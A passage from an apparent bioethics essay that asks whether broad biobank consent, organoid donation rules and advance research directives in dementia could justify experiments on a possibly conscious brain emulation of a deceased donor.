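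A brain bank could repeat the mistake with Ruth. "Models" can be read to include an emulation, much as "health-related" can be read to include an insurer's calculations. Another problem is that a committee might approve a study that only maps her synapses, and a different laboratory might later use the map to start an emulation.

### What participants think

Many participants trust biobanks to make these decisions for them. For *The research relationship* (2025), Thompson, Lyle and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants between November 2022 and August 2023. UK Biobank wanted to use tissue that hospitals had kept from participants' biopsies. The consent form covered medical records but did not mention tissue, and in an internal survey about half the respondents had not realised that their records might include tissue. The Human Tissue Authority, the regulator, held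 that consent should ensure people are not surprised by how researchers use their contributions, and thought UK Biobank might need to ask participants for consent again.

The focus group participants did not want to be asked again. They supported access to the tissue, even those who had never known it was there, and regarded such decisions as UK Biobank's responsibility. "Choose your researchers carefully and let them get on with it," one said. They mentioned the ethics committees, the regular communications and the reminders that they could withdraw. Thompson and colleagues conclude that consent begins a relationship, and that maintaining it matters more than the exact wording of the form.

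The participants were probably among UK Biobank's more engaged volunteers, and a member of its staff attended each session to answer questions afterwards. The participants were also discussing only a small extension of what they had agreed to. One was reassured by the absence of any scandal, but all the groups met before The Observer's report on the insurers.

van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues found more reservations. They interviewed 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organisations by telephone between October 2022 and March 2023. Most of the approval was for reusing medical data under rules that differed from broad consent. Interviewees criticised broad consent itself for providing too little information, having no concrete research aim and lasting too long. The sample was small, and the members came from organisations with their own patient registries, which the researchers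 thought would make them more favourable, if anything.

One representative with a little-understood illness was willing to take part "as long as it doesn't hurt and as long as it doesn't kill me". Research on stored data meets that condition automatically. The British groups' trust also depended on continuing contact, and a biobank can't keep in touch with a dead donor.

### Applying the argument to an emulation

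The premise that the risks are small and mainly concern privacy is roughly true of Ruth's scan, although the scan might reveal memories as well as medical facts. It isn't true of experiments on a running emulation that may be conscious. Experiment A, the hour of increased working memory, may be harmless, but if it caused confusion or panic, the emulation would feel it, and better data security would not prevent that. Experiment B permanently changes what distresses the emulation. In Experiment C, some of the 100 settings may cause suffering, and the researchers delete 99 copies at the end.

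If researchers proposed Experiment A to a living volunteer, they would have to describe the procedure, its duration and its foreseeable risks, and tell the volunteer that they could stop at any time. US rules allow broad consent only for stored information and samples, so it couldn't replace this disclosure. Barnes and colleagues, who accept less specific consent for biobanks, still consider study-specific consent essential for interventions with significant risks to health. The lighter rules for stored data are acceptable because the data can't feel anything. If an emulation can feel, that reason doesn't apply to it, though a laboratory might argue that the emulation is stored information and that running it is just another way of reusing data.

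Defenders of broad consent rarely need to state their premise that a sample cannot be harmed, because it is so obvious for blood. It is less obvious for some newer collections. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes "living biobanks" of cells and organoids that multiply indefinitely, and brain organoids raise questions about consciousness. A conscious emulation could be harmed, so someone other than the donor may have a claim that the donor cannot waive. Biobanks already face a mild version of this problem, because a donor's genes reveal something about relatives who never consented. Ruth's cousins might lose some privacy, whereas the emulation would undergo the experiment.

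The right to withdraw fails as a safeguard because Ruth dies before any of the experiments begin. UK Biobank also keeps using samples after a participant's death, but nothing done to the samples can then hurt the participant. Unless the right to withdraw passes to the emulation, nobody has it when it is most needed. Even if it does, Experiment B might weaken the distress that would lead the emulation to use it, and withdrawing would not help a copy that researchers had already deleted. The WMA does say that biobanks should make reasonable efforts to seek consent from people who gain or regain the capacity to give it, which is the closest these rules come to requiring researchers to ask the emulation.

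American researchers can often avoid asking for consent by removing identifiers from samples and data. This would not work for an emulation. A laboratory could delete Ruth's name from the file, but the emulation would still remember her name, her address and her daughter, and removing those memories would itself be an experiment.

The cost of contacting donors again matters a lot when there are half a million of them. In Ruth's case, researchers can't contact the donor at all, but the emulation is already running on their computers. If it can answer, asking it costs almost nothing. If it can't, the reason for going ahead without its answer must be something other than saving money.

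Committee review remains useful, and it matters more for an emulation than for a blood sample. A committee could reject Experiment C, require researchers to try Experiment A on isolated circuits first, or set conditions for stopping. Its review would have to go beyond the "limited" review that US rules allow for some research under broad consent, which mainly checks whether a study falls within what donors agreed to. The committee should also be independent of the laboratory. UK Biobank replaced its independent ethics council with an in-house committee, and Barn thinks this may have weakened a body that critics already called "toothless".

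A committee still can't supply the missing consent. A biobank's committee interprets the permission donors gave for the use of their own samples. Reviewing experiments on an emulation that has agreed to nothing would be closer to reviewing research on young children, where committees also require a parent's permission and limit the risk.

Suppose the bank's form had told Ruth that emulations might be conscious and that experiments would change their memory, mood and motivation. A reasonable reader would then expect Experiment A and probably Experiment B. Experiment C would need its own description, because a person can agree to changes in an emulation without imagining that researchers will make 100 copies and delete 99. Such a form would avoid UK Biobank's mistake and could meet the reasonable-person requirement. It would show what Ruth was willing to allow, but the experiments would be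 done to the emulation, so her consent could authorize them only if she had the right to waive the emulation's claims.

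## Donated cells that might become conscious

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from human cells, often skin cells. They are very unlikely to be conscious today, but unlike a blood sample, they may eventually be capable of being harmed. If they ever became conscious, someone who had given a few skin cells would have helped to make something with interests of its own, which is roughly Ruth's position. Bioethicists have been arguing since at least 2018 about what researchers should tell these donors and what researchers would owe to conscious organoids.

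### What scientists can grow

Researchers usually make an organoid by reprogramming a donor's cells into stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. With the right nutrients and chemical signals, the stem cells arrange themselves into tissue that resembles part of a developing brain. *Neural organoids*, published by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics in May 2026, describes a typical organoid as lentil-sized, with several million cells. It stops growing at a few millimetres across because it has no blood vessels to feed its centre. Most organoids resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, although laboratories have kept some alive for up to five years.

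The Stanford law professor Henry Greely says of brain organoids in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), "Whatever else they are, they aren't brains." They are far too small and lack a brain's architecture. The Nuffield Council says current organoids are too simple for sentience, by which it means the capacity for feelings such as pain or pleasure.

Researchers are working to overcome these limits. They can fuse several organoids into an "assembloid", and a Stanford team has linked four to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The bioethicist Alta Charo explains in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. An organoid transplanted into an animal gains a blood supply. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*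 (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which human organoids grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere of a rat's brain, and stimulating them changed the rat's behaviour.

The electrical evidence is hard to interpret. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, cites a finding that six-month-old organoids produce activity resembling that of premature babies. She also cites the reply that scientists know too little about how babies' brains are wired to make a solid comparison. She points out that treating organoids as unfeeling because of that ignorance would discourage anyone from finding out more.

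### An early warning about consent

In 2018, Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues asked in *Nature* whether ordinary informed consent was adequate for this research. Scientists generally described their plans to cell donors only in broad terms. Because people associate their sense of self so closely with their brains, the group thought donors might deserve more openness and firmer assurances. They gave the example of fertility patients who donate spare embryos to research and are assured that the embryos won't be used to create a baby.

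That example fits emulation well. The fertility clinic recognises that a person may be glad to help research and still object strongly to the research creating a new person. Ruth's form doesn't assure her that this won't happen, and it has no question about whether she wants that assurance.

Farahany and Greely's group also asked whether a sufficiently advanced organoid might need someone like a guardian, independent of the researchers, to look after its welfare. They treated this question separately from the donor's consent, which much of the later debate has focused on.

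### How consciousness complicates consent

*The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed treatment of the problem. It begins with two uncertainties, one scientific and one moral. The scientific uncertainty is whether organoids are conscious, since there is no established test for consciousness and the main theories disagree. Global workspace theory requires long-range connections across the cortex, which organoids lack, whereas integrated information theory might count some existing organoids as conscious. The moral uncertainty is about which experiences matter. Most people agree that pain does, but an organoid might have experiences that feel neither good nor bad, perhaps a bare sensation of light, and philosophers disagree about whether those matter at all.

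Both uncertainties are a problem for broad consent, because the donor agrees before anyone has proposed an organoid study. Some donors would object to researchers creating a possibly conscious being from their cells, so we can't assume that a general agreement to medical research includes it. Kataoka and colleagues draw on Greely's 2020 argument that broad consent is insufficient for "controversial uses", meaning uses to which some donors may be expected to object. For such uses, researchers should obtain explicit consent based on the details of the project. If they already hold cells under broad consent, they should go back to the donors to ask for it.

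Read literally, Greely's rule would cover a great deal, since some donors object to any commercial use of their tissue. The rule presumably applies only when objections are fairly common or fairly serious. Organoids that might be conscious seem to qualify, based on the only interview study Kataoka and colleagues found on the question. In that study, Haselager and colleagues interviewed 28 Dutch citizens, many of whom were willing to donate cells for brain organoids if they received enough information. But participants raised moral concerns when asked to suppose that the organoids were conscious. Many opposed organoids with advanced mental abilities, and others opposed any consciousness. They worried about misuse, about making human beings seem less special, and about the organoids' own welfare.

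Some willing donors had reservations once they considered consciousness, although 28 interviews cannot show how common these objections are. A general consent form would not have revealed those reservations. For the same reason, Ruth's willingness to support "any research" is weak evidence of what she would have said about an emulation.

Asking donors about each project solves only part of the problem. Researchers could describe a particular organoid, but they might be unable to say whether it would be conscious or how much that would matter. People do consent to uncertain risks, and Kataoka and colleagues accept that this is part of a donor's right to decide for herself. But they think very great uncertainty could make the consent invalid, though they don't say how great. They consider valid consent possible for today's simple organoids.

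Kataoka and colleagues' most important argument would apply even if the donor understood everything. Consent can justify a risky drug trial largely because the volunteer who agrees to it bears the risk. In organoid research, the organoid might bear the risk, and a donor's comfort with the moral uncertainty doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Kataoka and colleagues compare this with research that puts human cells into animals. The cell donor must agree, but that agreement doesn't show that the animals' suffering is justified, so a separate review has to decide that.

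They make three proposals:

1. Researchers should obtain consent for each organoid project, and ask again where possible.
2. They should explain both uncertainties to donors, and assure them that ethical oversight will keep the research at least minimally acceptable.
3. They should actually protect the organoids, starting with the principles used in animal research: replace, reduce and refine. That means using something that can't suffer where possible, using fewer subjects, and causing less suffering.

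The second proposal's assurance is meant to keep donors from becoming complicit in wrongdoing. Kataoka and colleagues think someone who hears of no safeguards should refuse to donate, even if they don't care what happens to organoids. They count this as another reason to prefer project-specific consent. I am not convinced, because a broad consent form could promise the same safeguards. Their better reason for asking about each project is that some donors would say no.

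The third proposal also has problems. Jackson reports the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki's objection that precaution treats harming a conscious organoid as a worse mistake than forbidding useful research on an unconscious one, an assumption that needs an argument. Excessive caution would harm patients with brain diseases. The animal principles also become circular if scientists have to replace animals with organoids and organoids with animals. These are reasons to adjust the protections to the evidence, and Jackson favours a moderate version that tries to minimise suffering without banning the research.

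### The donor's interests and the organoid's

Discussions of organoid consent can easily confuse the donor's interest in how researchers use her cells with any interests the resulting tissue may have. An example shows how different these interests are.

Suppose Daniel, who has chronic pain, gives skin cells to a laboratory. The researchers explain that they will use the cells to grow a model of the pain pathway, stimulate it for weeks and test painkillers on it. They also tell him that this model is much more complex than earlier ones and might be able to feel pain. Daniel understands, thinks it over and agrees. The laboratory protects his privacy, sends him regular updates and promises to stop if he changes his mind. Daniel has no complaint, but if the model can feel pain, neither his consent nor the laboratory's good treatment of him reduces that pain.

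Now suppose a company takes leftover cells from the same sample without asking Daniel. It grows a simple organoid that feels nothing and trains it to play a video game. The company has wronged only Daniel.

Better consent procedures would have prevented the second wrong but not the first. They might even select for the donors least troubled by the first. Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues observe in their paper on transplantation that even if only 5% of potential donors agreed to this research, scientists could still make many organoids from their cells. A strict consent rule would protect the other 95% from taking part in research they reject, but it might not spare any organoids.

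Daniel may care how the organoid fares. If he does, its welfare is one of his interests, and telling him about the safeguards respects that interest. But an organoid's protection can't depend on whether its donor cares about it.

This is why I would resist the suggestion in Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, that protecting organoids may be a precondition of valid informed consent. Daniel's consent looks valid. It releases the researchers from duties they owed to him concerning his cells, but it doesn't change any duties they owe to the organoid. Calling his consent invalid suggests that a better conversation with him might fix the problem.

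*Xenocortical mice* describes an arrangement called "consent for governance," in which donors agree to let a standing committee approve new uses of their cells, and the committee must consider the donors' best interests. This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen uses, but it has a similar limit, because somebody would also have to consider the organoid's interests.

### The gap in UK law

British law only partly protects the donor and doesn't protect the organoid. The Human Tissue Act's consent rules don't cover material created outside the body, including cell lines and cells that have divided in culture. Doctors need Daniel's consent to take the skin sample, but once a laboratory has turned it into a stem cell line, the Act doesn't require his consent to grow an organoid from it. Neither the Act nor the health service's research rules require an ethics committee to approve the research.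 Jackson points out that organoid research therefore faces fewer restrictions than research on tissue taken directly from a donor.

Cell banks fill some of the gap. The European Bank for induced pluripotent Stem Cells, for example, checks what donors agreed to and makes researchers sign an agreement about acceptable uses. Scientists who transplant an organoid into a mouse also need a licence under the law on animal experiments, which protects the mouse, but an organoid that stays in its dish has no equivalent protection.

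Jackson wrote in 2024 that this lack of regulation "looks increasingly untenable". She then chaired a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group, which concluded in 2026 that legislation would be premature because there was no evidence that current organoids could be sentient. The group preferred guidance that would be kept under review. The Council recommended that consent forms mention possible organoid uses "where those uses can realistically be envisaged", and that guidance identify experimental steps that may indicate developing sentience. Because the second recommendation concerns the organoid's interests, a better consent form could not replace it. In October 2026 the Council announced in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* that it would lead an alliance to write the guidance.

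According to the Dana Foundation's *Toward global oversight of human neural organoid and assembloid research*, no international body monitors the field as a whole, and university review boards judge one study at a time. When seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California in November 2025, one of their questions was what donors should know.

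A proposal about computers that run on brain organoids comes closer to Ruth's case. According to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, researchers should preferably create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to this use. Failing that, they should ask earlier donors again. An independent committee should decide about existing samples only if neither is possible. A laboratory that followed this order would look for a donor who had explicitly agreed to emulation before it considered using Ruth's scan. It couldn't ask Ruth again, but the convenience of already having her scan would not be a good reason to go straight to the committee.

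### How an emulation differs

An organoid grown from Ruth's skin would share her genes, as an identical twin would, but its connections would have formed in a dish. Her emulation would reproduce the connections her brain formed over 71 years. Donors may feel attached even to an organoid. Jackson quotes the science writer Philip Ball, whose skin cells were grown into one, describing himself as "oddly fond of those cells". Ruth would have much more reason to care about an emulation, so if organoids count as a controversial use under Greely's rule, emulation certainly does.

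The organoid would have none of Ruth's memories, because her skin cells never held them and reprogramming returns those cells to an embryo-like state. The emulation is supposed to have all of her memories, so some of Ruth's private history would also seem to the emulation to be its own.

An organoid can't say how it feels. Researchers can look for signs of pain in an injured animal, such as whether it chooses to take a painkiller, but an organoid has no behaviour of that kind, and scientists disagree about what its electrical activity shows. A successful emulation could object in plain English. This wouldn't prove that it was conscious, since a faithful model of Ruth's brain would presumably talk as she did whether or not it felt anything, but the researchers would still have an objection to answer. Starting the emulation without a voice wouldn't solve the problem. Jackson describes a related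 argument that raising animals with human brain tissue in conditions that stop them developing advanced mental abilities would remove the concern about their moral status. The bioethicist Julian Koplin replied that one could raise children that way too, and nobody would think this made it acceptable to experiment on them.

It is harder to say whether an organoid or an emulation is more likely to be conscious. An organoid consists of living human neurons but has very little of a brain's organisation, while a complete emulation would have that organisation but no living cells. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's biological material should worry more about future organoids. A functionalist should worry much more about the emulation, which would have the long-range connections that organoids lack. Unlike an organoid, the emulation would also be modelled on a brain that was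 certainly conscious.

Researchers can apply the animal principles to emulations without settling this. They could test a change on a model of one circuit before trying it on a whole mind, and they would need a very good reason to start 100 copies in Experiment C if five would do. An organoid can't take part in the decision, so this kind of protection may be all anyone can offer it. Ruth's emulation might be able to take part, and a laboratory that relied only on her signature and a careful committee would be treating the emulation as if it were an organoid.

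## Advance directives for research during dementia

In dementia research, a competent person can consent to experiments that will take place when she is still conscious but can no longer understand them or decide for herself. Someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, for example, writes down which studies she would accept, and researchers may carry them out years later. Unlike a blood sample or an organoid, she can feel the needle and pull her arm away. This practice is the closest existing one to Ruth's case. Ethicists and legislators disagree about how far the earlier consent extends.

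### How a directive works

In an advance research directive, a competent person states which research they accept or refuse after losing the capacity to consent. *Beyond competence* (Jongsma and van de Vathorst, 2015) introduces the idea through Mr. Jansen, who has had dementia for four years. His wife must now decide whether he joins a trial of a treatment for cognitive decline. In a directive, he could have told her which studies he would accept and how much risk and discomfort he would tolerate.

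A directive takes effect only when its author can no longer decide about the study in question. A dementia diagnosis alone doesn't establish this. In England and Wales, capacity also includes being able to retain the relevant information, according to the Health Research Authority's guidance *Mental Capacity Act* (updated May 2026). Someone may be able to make a simple decision but not a complex one, and capacity can come and go. As long as Mr. Jansen can decide about a study himself, researchers have to ask him, whatever he wrote earlier.

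Directives usually work alongside a proxy. A doctor can't tell a newly diagnosed patient about a trial that nobody has designed yet, so somebody must later judge whether the trial fits what the patient wrote. Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, recommends that patients write instructions and also appoint a relative or close friend to apply them to a particular study. Most dementia trials already need a caregiver to take part. The proxy can also watch for distress during the trial.

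Jongsma and van de Vathorst give three reasons not to leave decisions about research entirely to a proxy. Proxies often misjudge what the patient would want, and some are too reluctant while others agree to studies that don't fit the patient's values. Many find the task stressful and feel guilty about it. And because a proxy's permission carries less moral authority than a person's own consent, the law lets proxies agree only to research that may benefit the patient or that carries very little risk. A directive could help with all three problems, but not every patient wants it to be final. In one study Jongsma and van de Vathorst cite, most people with dementia would have given their proxy at least some leeway to depart from their preferences if the proxy had better information.

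### The case for precedent autonomy

Precedent autonomy is the authority of a person's earlier competent decisions over what is done to them later. Jongsma and van de Vathorst defend it roughly as follows:

1. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting their competent decisions, and many of those decisions concern the future.
2. The mere passage of time doesn't cancel a decision. A marriage or a mortgage remains valid after one of the parties develops dementia.
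3. Someone who can no longer reaffirm a decision has not revoked it.
4. The earlier decision therefore stands unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise.

The third step is the most important. A patient who has forgotten her values hasn't reconsidered and rejected them, so it would be odd to treat her forgetting as a change of mind. Jongsma and van de Vathorst compare her to a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions before losing consciousness. He can't repeat his refusal, but doctors should still respect it.

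The examples are weaker support for research on a patient who resists. The unconscious Witness has no present wish that conflicts with his earlier one. He also asked doctors to leave him alone, whereas someone who signs a research directive invites people to do something to him. A mortgage binds the borrower, but it doesn't permit the bank to hurt him. The argument shows that the earlier decision counts, but not that it should prevail over a present protest.

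Jongsma and van de Vathorst distinguish the risk of a study from its burden, and they don't claim that an advance directive should settle both. Suppose Mr. Jansen agrees in advance to a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower back. Judging whether the chance of a complication is acceptable requires competence, and his judgment will remain sound if the information he received was accurate. The burden is what he experiences during the procedure. He may have expected a few unpleasant minutes and instead be terrified because he no longer knows why strangers are holding him still. His directive can settle whether the risk was acceptable, but only his reactions on the day show how bad the procedure is for him.

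If he resists more than expected, they think the researchers should stop the procedure. But they think he may stay in the trial and the researchers may try again later, because momentary resistance isn't a considered rejection of the directive. This seems reasonable for a patient who has one bad morning, but if he resists at every visit, continuing to try would amount to ignoring him.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser objects that nobody can give informed consent in advance to research during dementia, because nobody competent knows what having dementia is like. People may overestimate or underestimate the suffering. Jongsma and van de Vathorst reply that a young person can't know whether she will like a tattoo at 65, but the decision to get one is still hers to make. The comparison is imperfect, since a tattoo is done when she consents, while the research happens later, when the person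 may object. But it does show that a decision can be valid without accurate foresight. Dresser's objection also counts against proxy consent, since proxies don't know what dementia is like either and have to imagine it for someone else.

### Dworkin and Dresser on Margo

Margo was a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who appeared very happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document asking that, if she developed Alzheimer's, she not be treated for any other serious illness, or even that she be killed. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors would have to either withhold them from a cheerful woman or disregard what she wrote. Porteri describes how Dworkin and Dresser answer this dilemma.

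Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain. Critical interests concern what gives a life its meaning and coherence, such as raising children well or being independent. He thinks critical interests matter much more, even to the person whose pleasures are at stake. Margo can no longer judge what would make her life as a whole a good one, but she once could. Her directive expressed that judgment, so on his view following it is a way of caring for her.

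Dresser thinks decisions should depend on the interests the patient has now. Dignity, privacy and bodily integrity matter to most competent adults, but they may mean nothing to someone with severe dementia. Margo's enjoyment still matters to her. If doctors let her die to honor values she no longer has, they may seriously harm her, and she will get no benefit she could appreciate.

Porteri agrees with Dworkin when the person has written a directive. She concedes that not everybody wants a life that is consistent to the end, but she treats writing a directive as proof that its author wanted one. That does not follow, because people also write directives to spare their families a hard decision, and someone may state a preference without wanting it to override her later happiness. A directive is good evidence of a critical interest only if its author explained why the matter was important to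 her and what should happen if she later seemed content.

Both views assume that Margo is the same person who signed the directive. Some philosophers deny this. Porteri replies partly that the patient still has the same body, but this argument would not apply to an emulation.

The dispute changes when the directive is about research. Suppose Margo had agreed to monthly blood tests for a study that could not benefit her. If she holds out her arm cheerfully, Dworkin could say that the test serves her critical interest in being useful. Dresser would see no benefit to the present Margo, and so would accept the test only if it hardly bothered her. They might well both allow the test, for different reasons.

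If Margo screams at the sight of the needle, Dresser would stop the blood test. Dworkin's ranking of interests seems to favor continuing, at least if helping science was central to Margo's idea of a good life. That is hard to accept, because researchers can usually recruit somebody else and her earlier generosity doesn't make her less frightened. One can agree with Dworkin about the antibiotics and still think the blood test must stop.

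### General information and specific studies

A healthy volunteer learns about a particular trial before joining it, but someone writing a directive can learn only about types of research, for example that dementia studies often involve memory tests, brain scans and blood samples. In *Advance research directives*, Heinrichs (2021) calls the first "token disclosure" and the second "type disclosure", terms he takes from earlier work by Scholten and colleagues. Requiring token disclosure would make directives useless, since the details of a trial aren't available years ahead. But accepting type disclosure only for people who will be unable to protect themselves looks like a double standard.

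Defenders of directives usually argue that weaker consent is good enough in these circumstances. Heinrichs thinks this concedes too much, and rejects the idea that consent gets better the more a person knows. He treats consent as an act of communication between two parties. They must share an understanding of how the research will affect the person consenting, but that person needn't understand every detail of the research. How much information is enough depends on the study, its risks and the relationship between the parties. Heinrichs concludes that accepting directives cannot involve a double standard, because the amount of information required already varies from case to case.

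Heinrichs attaches demanding conditions to this. A family doctor should discuss research with the patient repeatedly over the years and record her preferences, perhaps using current studies as examples. But the doctor won't be doing the research, and consent must be given to someone. If researchers have no part in the conversation, the directive is only evidence for a proxy to use. Heinrichs therefore wants a representative of a research institution to meet the patient and agree on the directive with her, since she might gladly help one institution but distrust another.

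The theory works well for familiar procedures. A patient who has given blood many times knows roughly how another blood test would affect her, even if she knows nothing about the protein the researchers will measure. The theory is less helpful for a new intervention whose effects nobody can describe, because the two parties then lack the shared understanding that Heinrichs requires. The original worry also remains after abandoning a uniform standard, because someone still has to explain why type disclosure is enough for this patient and this study.

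Research directives also face stricter demands than treatment directives, partly because treatment directives are mostly refusals, which keep other people from intervening. If a treatment directive is unclear, doctors can fall back on what would be good for the patient. A study that offers her no benefit can't be defended that way, so its justification has to come almost entirely from her permission. Jongsma and van de Vathorst think that even a likely benefit would not be enough to enroll someone without authorization. Porteri sees no difference in moral value between the two kinds of directive, but for research she still wants limits on risk and a caregiver who shares the patient's choice. The stricter demands seem justified for research that does not benefit the patient.

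Treatment directives can fail for lack of detail too. Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025), in *New VSED Advance Directive*, describe Margot Bentley, a Canadian nurse who in 1991 asked for "no nourishment or liquids" if she became incurably ill. After she developed Alzheimer's disease, her nursing home spoon-fed her for years against her daughters' wishes. She had not mentioned feeding by mouth or said what should happen if she kept opening her mouth and swallowing. Pope and colleagues therefore advise anyone writing such a directive to decide what caregivers should do if the writer's later behavior seems to contradict it.

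### The limit on risk

Research on people who can't consent and won't benefit from it usually may involve only minimal risk and burden. The 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, which Heinrichs quotes, allows such research only if it also aims to improve the health of the group the person belongs to and can't be done with people who can consent.

"Minimal" is hard to define. The 2014 version of Germany's medicines act, the *Gesetz über den Verkehr mit Arzneimitteln* (1976), defined it for trials on children. Researchers had to expect any effect on health and any discomfort to be very slight and temporary. Typical examples are questionnaires, weighing and measuring, blood tests, and recordings of the heart's or brain's electrical activity. People disagree about even these procedures. One patient in Gieselmann, Gather and colleagues (2024), *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals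 with mild cognitive impairment*, was willing to help others but would not let anyone take blood for research.

Jongsma and van de Vathorst want directives to permit studies that carry more than minimal risk. They argue that the limit exists largely because proxies have weak authority, whereas a directive comes from the patient herself. A competent adult may accept such risk today for the benefit of others, so they think she should also be able to accept it in advance. Heinrichs thinks a general limit fits poorly with his view that standards should depend on context, but he leaves the matter open.

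There is good reason to keep the limit on risk for most directives, because agreeing to unknown studies is sensible only if their risk is capped, as with broad consent for blood samples. The case for an exception is stronger if the person writing the directive described a particular procedure, learned its risks and explicitly accepted them. Even then, her proxy would have to be free to withdraw her from the study, because she will be unable to reconsider if new risks emerge.

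### The law in Germany, England and the United States

Germany requires a directive for some research but doesn't treat it as sufficient. Before 2016, German law allowed drug trials on adults who could not consent only if the trial was expected to benefit them. The Bundestag changed this in a free vote in November 2016, as reported by the campaign group Gen-ethisches Netzwerk. The law now allows trials that benefit only other patients with the same disease, provided that the participant agreed in advance while competent and that the risk and burden are minimal. According to a Bundestag briefing on the bill, the patient's legal guardian then receives a full explanation and decides, on the basis of the directive, whether to consent to the particular trial.

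The change was controversial. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk objected to blanket declarations because the project doesn't exist yet when the patient signs, a criticism also made of broad consent. Others objected that such research used defenseless people for somebody else's purposes. The lawyer Jochen Taupitz reported this second objection in a statement to the Bundestag, where he argued for the European rules that permit the research. Requiring a directive partly answers it, since the patient chose to serve that purpose. The requirement doesn't answer the first objection, which may be why the guardian has to consent to the specific trial. BAG SELBSTHILFE (2022), an umbrella group for patients' organizations, still wanted official guidance to make clearer that the guardian's consent is also needed, and called for especially thorough medical advice before anyone signs.

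England and Wales give an advance agreement much less standing. According to the HRA, consent does not survive the loss of capacity, and a statement made in advance "does not amount to consent". Nobody else can consent for the patient either. Researchers must ask a consultee, normally a relative or friend, what the patient would have wanted. The consultee only advises, but researchers must follow advice against taking part. An ethics committee must also approve the study, which must concern the patient's condition. If the study won't benefit the patient, the risk must be negligible, and the study must not be unduly invasive or interfere significantly with the patient's freedom or privacy. Drug trials fall under separate regulations.

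An advance refusal is much stronger. Under section 33 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, researchers may not do anything that contradicts the patient's earlier statement. They also may not do anything to which he "appears to object", unless it is meant to protect him from harm or reduce pain. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* refer to "any signs of resistance", so the patient doesn't have to give a reason or even speak. If he indicates that he wants to leave the study, researchers must withdraw him without delay unless this would seriously endanger his health.

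Jongsma and van de Vathorst reported in 2015 that the United States had no general legal standard for these directives, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed patients to use them. A national bioethics commission had recommended officially recognizing them.

Suppose Mr. Jansen has agreed in a directive to give blood for dementia research that won't help him. A German drug trial would need both his directive and his guardian's consent. An English study outside the rules for drug trials could include him without a directive, and the one he wrote would only help his wife advise the researchers. In either country, he could stop the blood test by pulling his arm away. The German legislators stated that a patient's current preferences should always come first, but Gieselmann and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear which expressions count as a refusal.

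Researchers disregard a confused patient's "yes" but obey her "no", because consent requires capacity and an objection doesn't. This difference makes sense because obeying a mistaken "no" usually means the study loses one participant, while acting on a mistaken "yes" could expose the patient to something she would never have accepted.

### What people do when offered a directive

Few people have completed a research directive, even at a research hospital. Between March and September 2000, every adult admitted to the NIH Clinical Center received a document explaining directives. Only 11% completed one, and 13% of those who stated their preferences did not want to take part in future research. Heinrichs takes these figures from a study by Muthappan and colleagues, who concluded that requiring a formal directive could impede important research. Patients who come to a research hospital are probably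 more open to research than the general public. If uptake were similar in Germany, the law would exclude nearly nine in ten otherwise eligible patients.

The low figure doesn't show that people oppose directives. Many have never heard of them, and others prefer to leave the decision to their family. In a study of 149 people with dementia that Heinrichs cites, 82.9% were willing to hand future decisions about research to their proxies. Practical help may also lead more people to complete a directive. In a Canadian trial described by Gieselmann and colleagues, 80% of older people who received such help did so. It is less clear whether directives change much. Another trial, with 149 pairs of patients and proxies, found no significant difference in how many patients joined studies, how easy the decision was or how comfortable the proxies felt.

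Two German interview studies asked people with memory problems about advance research directives. In one, *Motivations for people with cognitive impairment to complete an advance research directive* (Jongsma, Perry and colleagues, 2020), Perry interviewed 24 people aged 45 to 85. Thirteen had noticed a decline that tests did not confirm, eight had mild cognitive impairment, and three were unsure of their diagnosis or did not want to share it. Most liked the idea of a directive, often because they wanted to make their own decisions, and several thought helping others was more important than benefiting themselves. Some feared they would be unable to get out again. One said that once something like this starts, it can't be stopped the way a car engine can. Others did not want to commit themselves to a situation they had never experienced.

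Gieselmann and colleagues interviewed seven people with mild cognitive impairment and six relatives in Frankfurt in 2019. None had heard of research directives, and the patients in particular found them hard to understand. The interviewers described someone who had agreed to research in a directive but now seemed reluctant when researchers approached her. The participants mostly wanted to respect her present refusal. "I think, pulling the arm away and then taking blood, I don't like that," one patient said. A relative said that a person with severe dementia still has a will, though perhaps a different one from a few years earlier. Some suggested asking again later, much as Jongsma and van de Vathorst do.

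In *'It's not making a decision, it's prompting the discussions'*, Shepherd, Hood and Wood (2024) report interviews with 27 people in the UK, held in 2023 for the CONSULT-ADVANCE study. Participants included researchers, health professionals, relatives and members of the public, but only two had a condition affecting their own memory or understanding. Most thought that a person's recorded preferences should inform but not bind whoever decides later, though one of the two people with such a condition wanted the document to be legally binding. Some participants would give a refusal more weight than an agreement, because they thought someone who knows the patient should check that an agreement still fits. English law makes a similar distinction between refusals and agreements.

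These samples are small, and people who volunteer to talk about research probably favor it more than most people do, so the interviews can't show how common each view is. But patients, relatives and professionals in two countries with different laws were mostly reluctant to let a signed directive decide everything, a rule that could harm the patients most.

### Five conditions for relying on a directive

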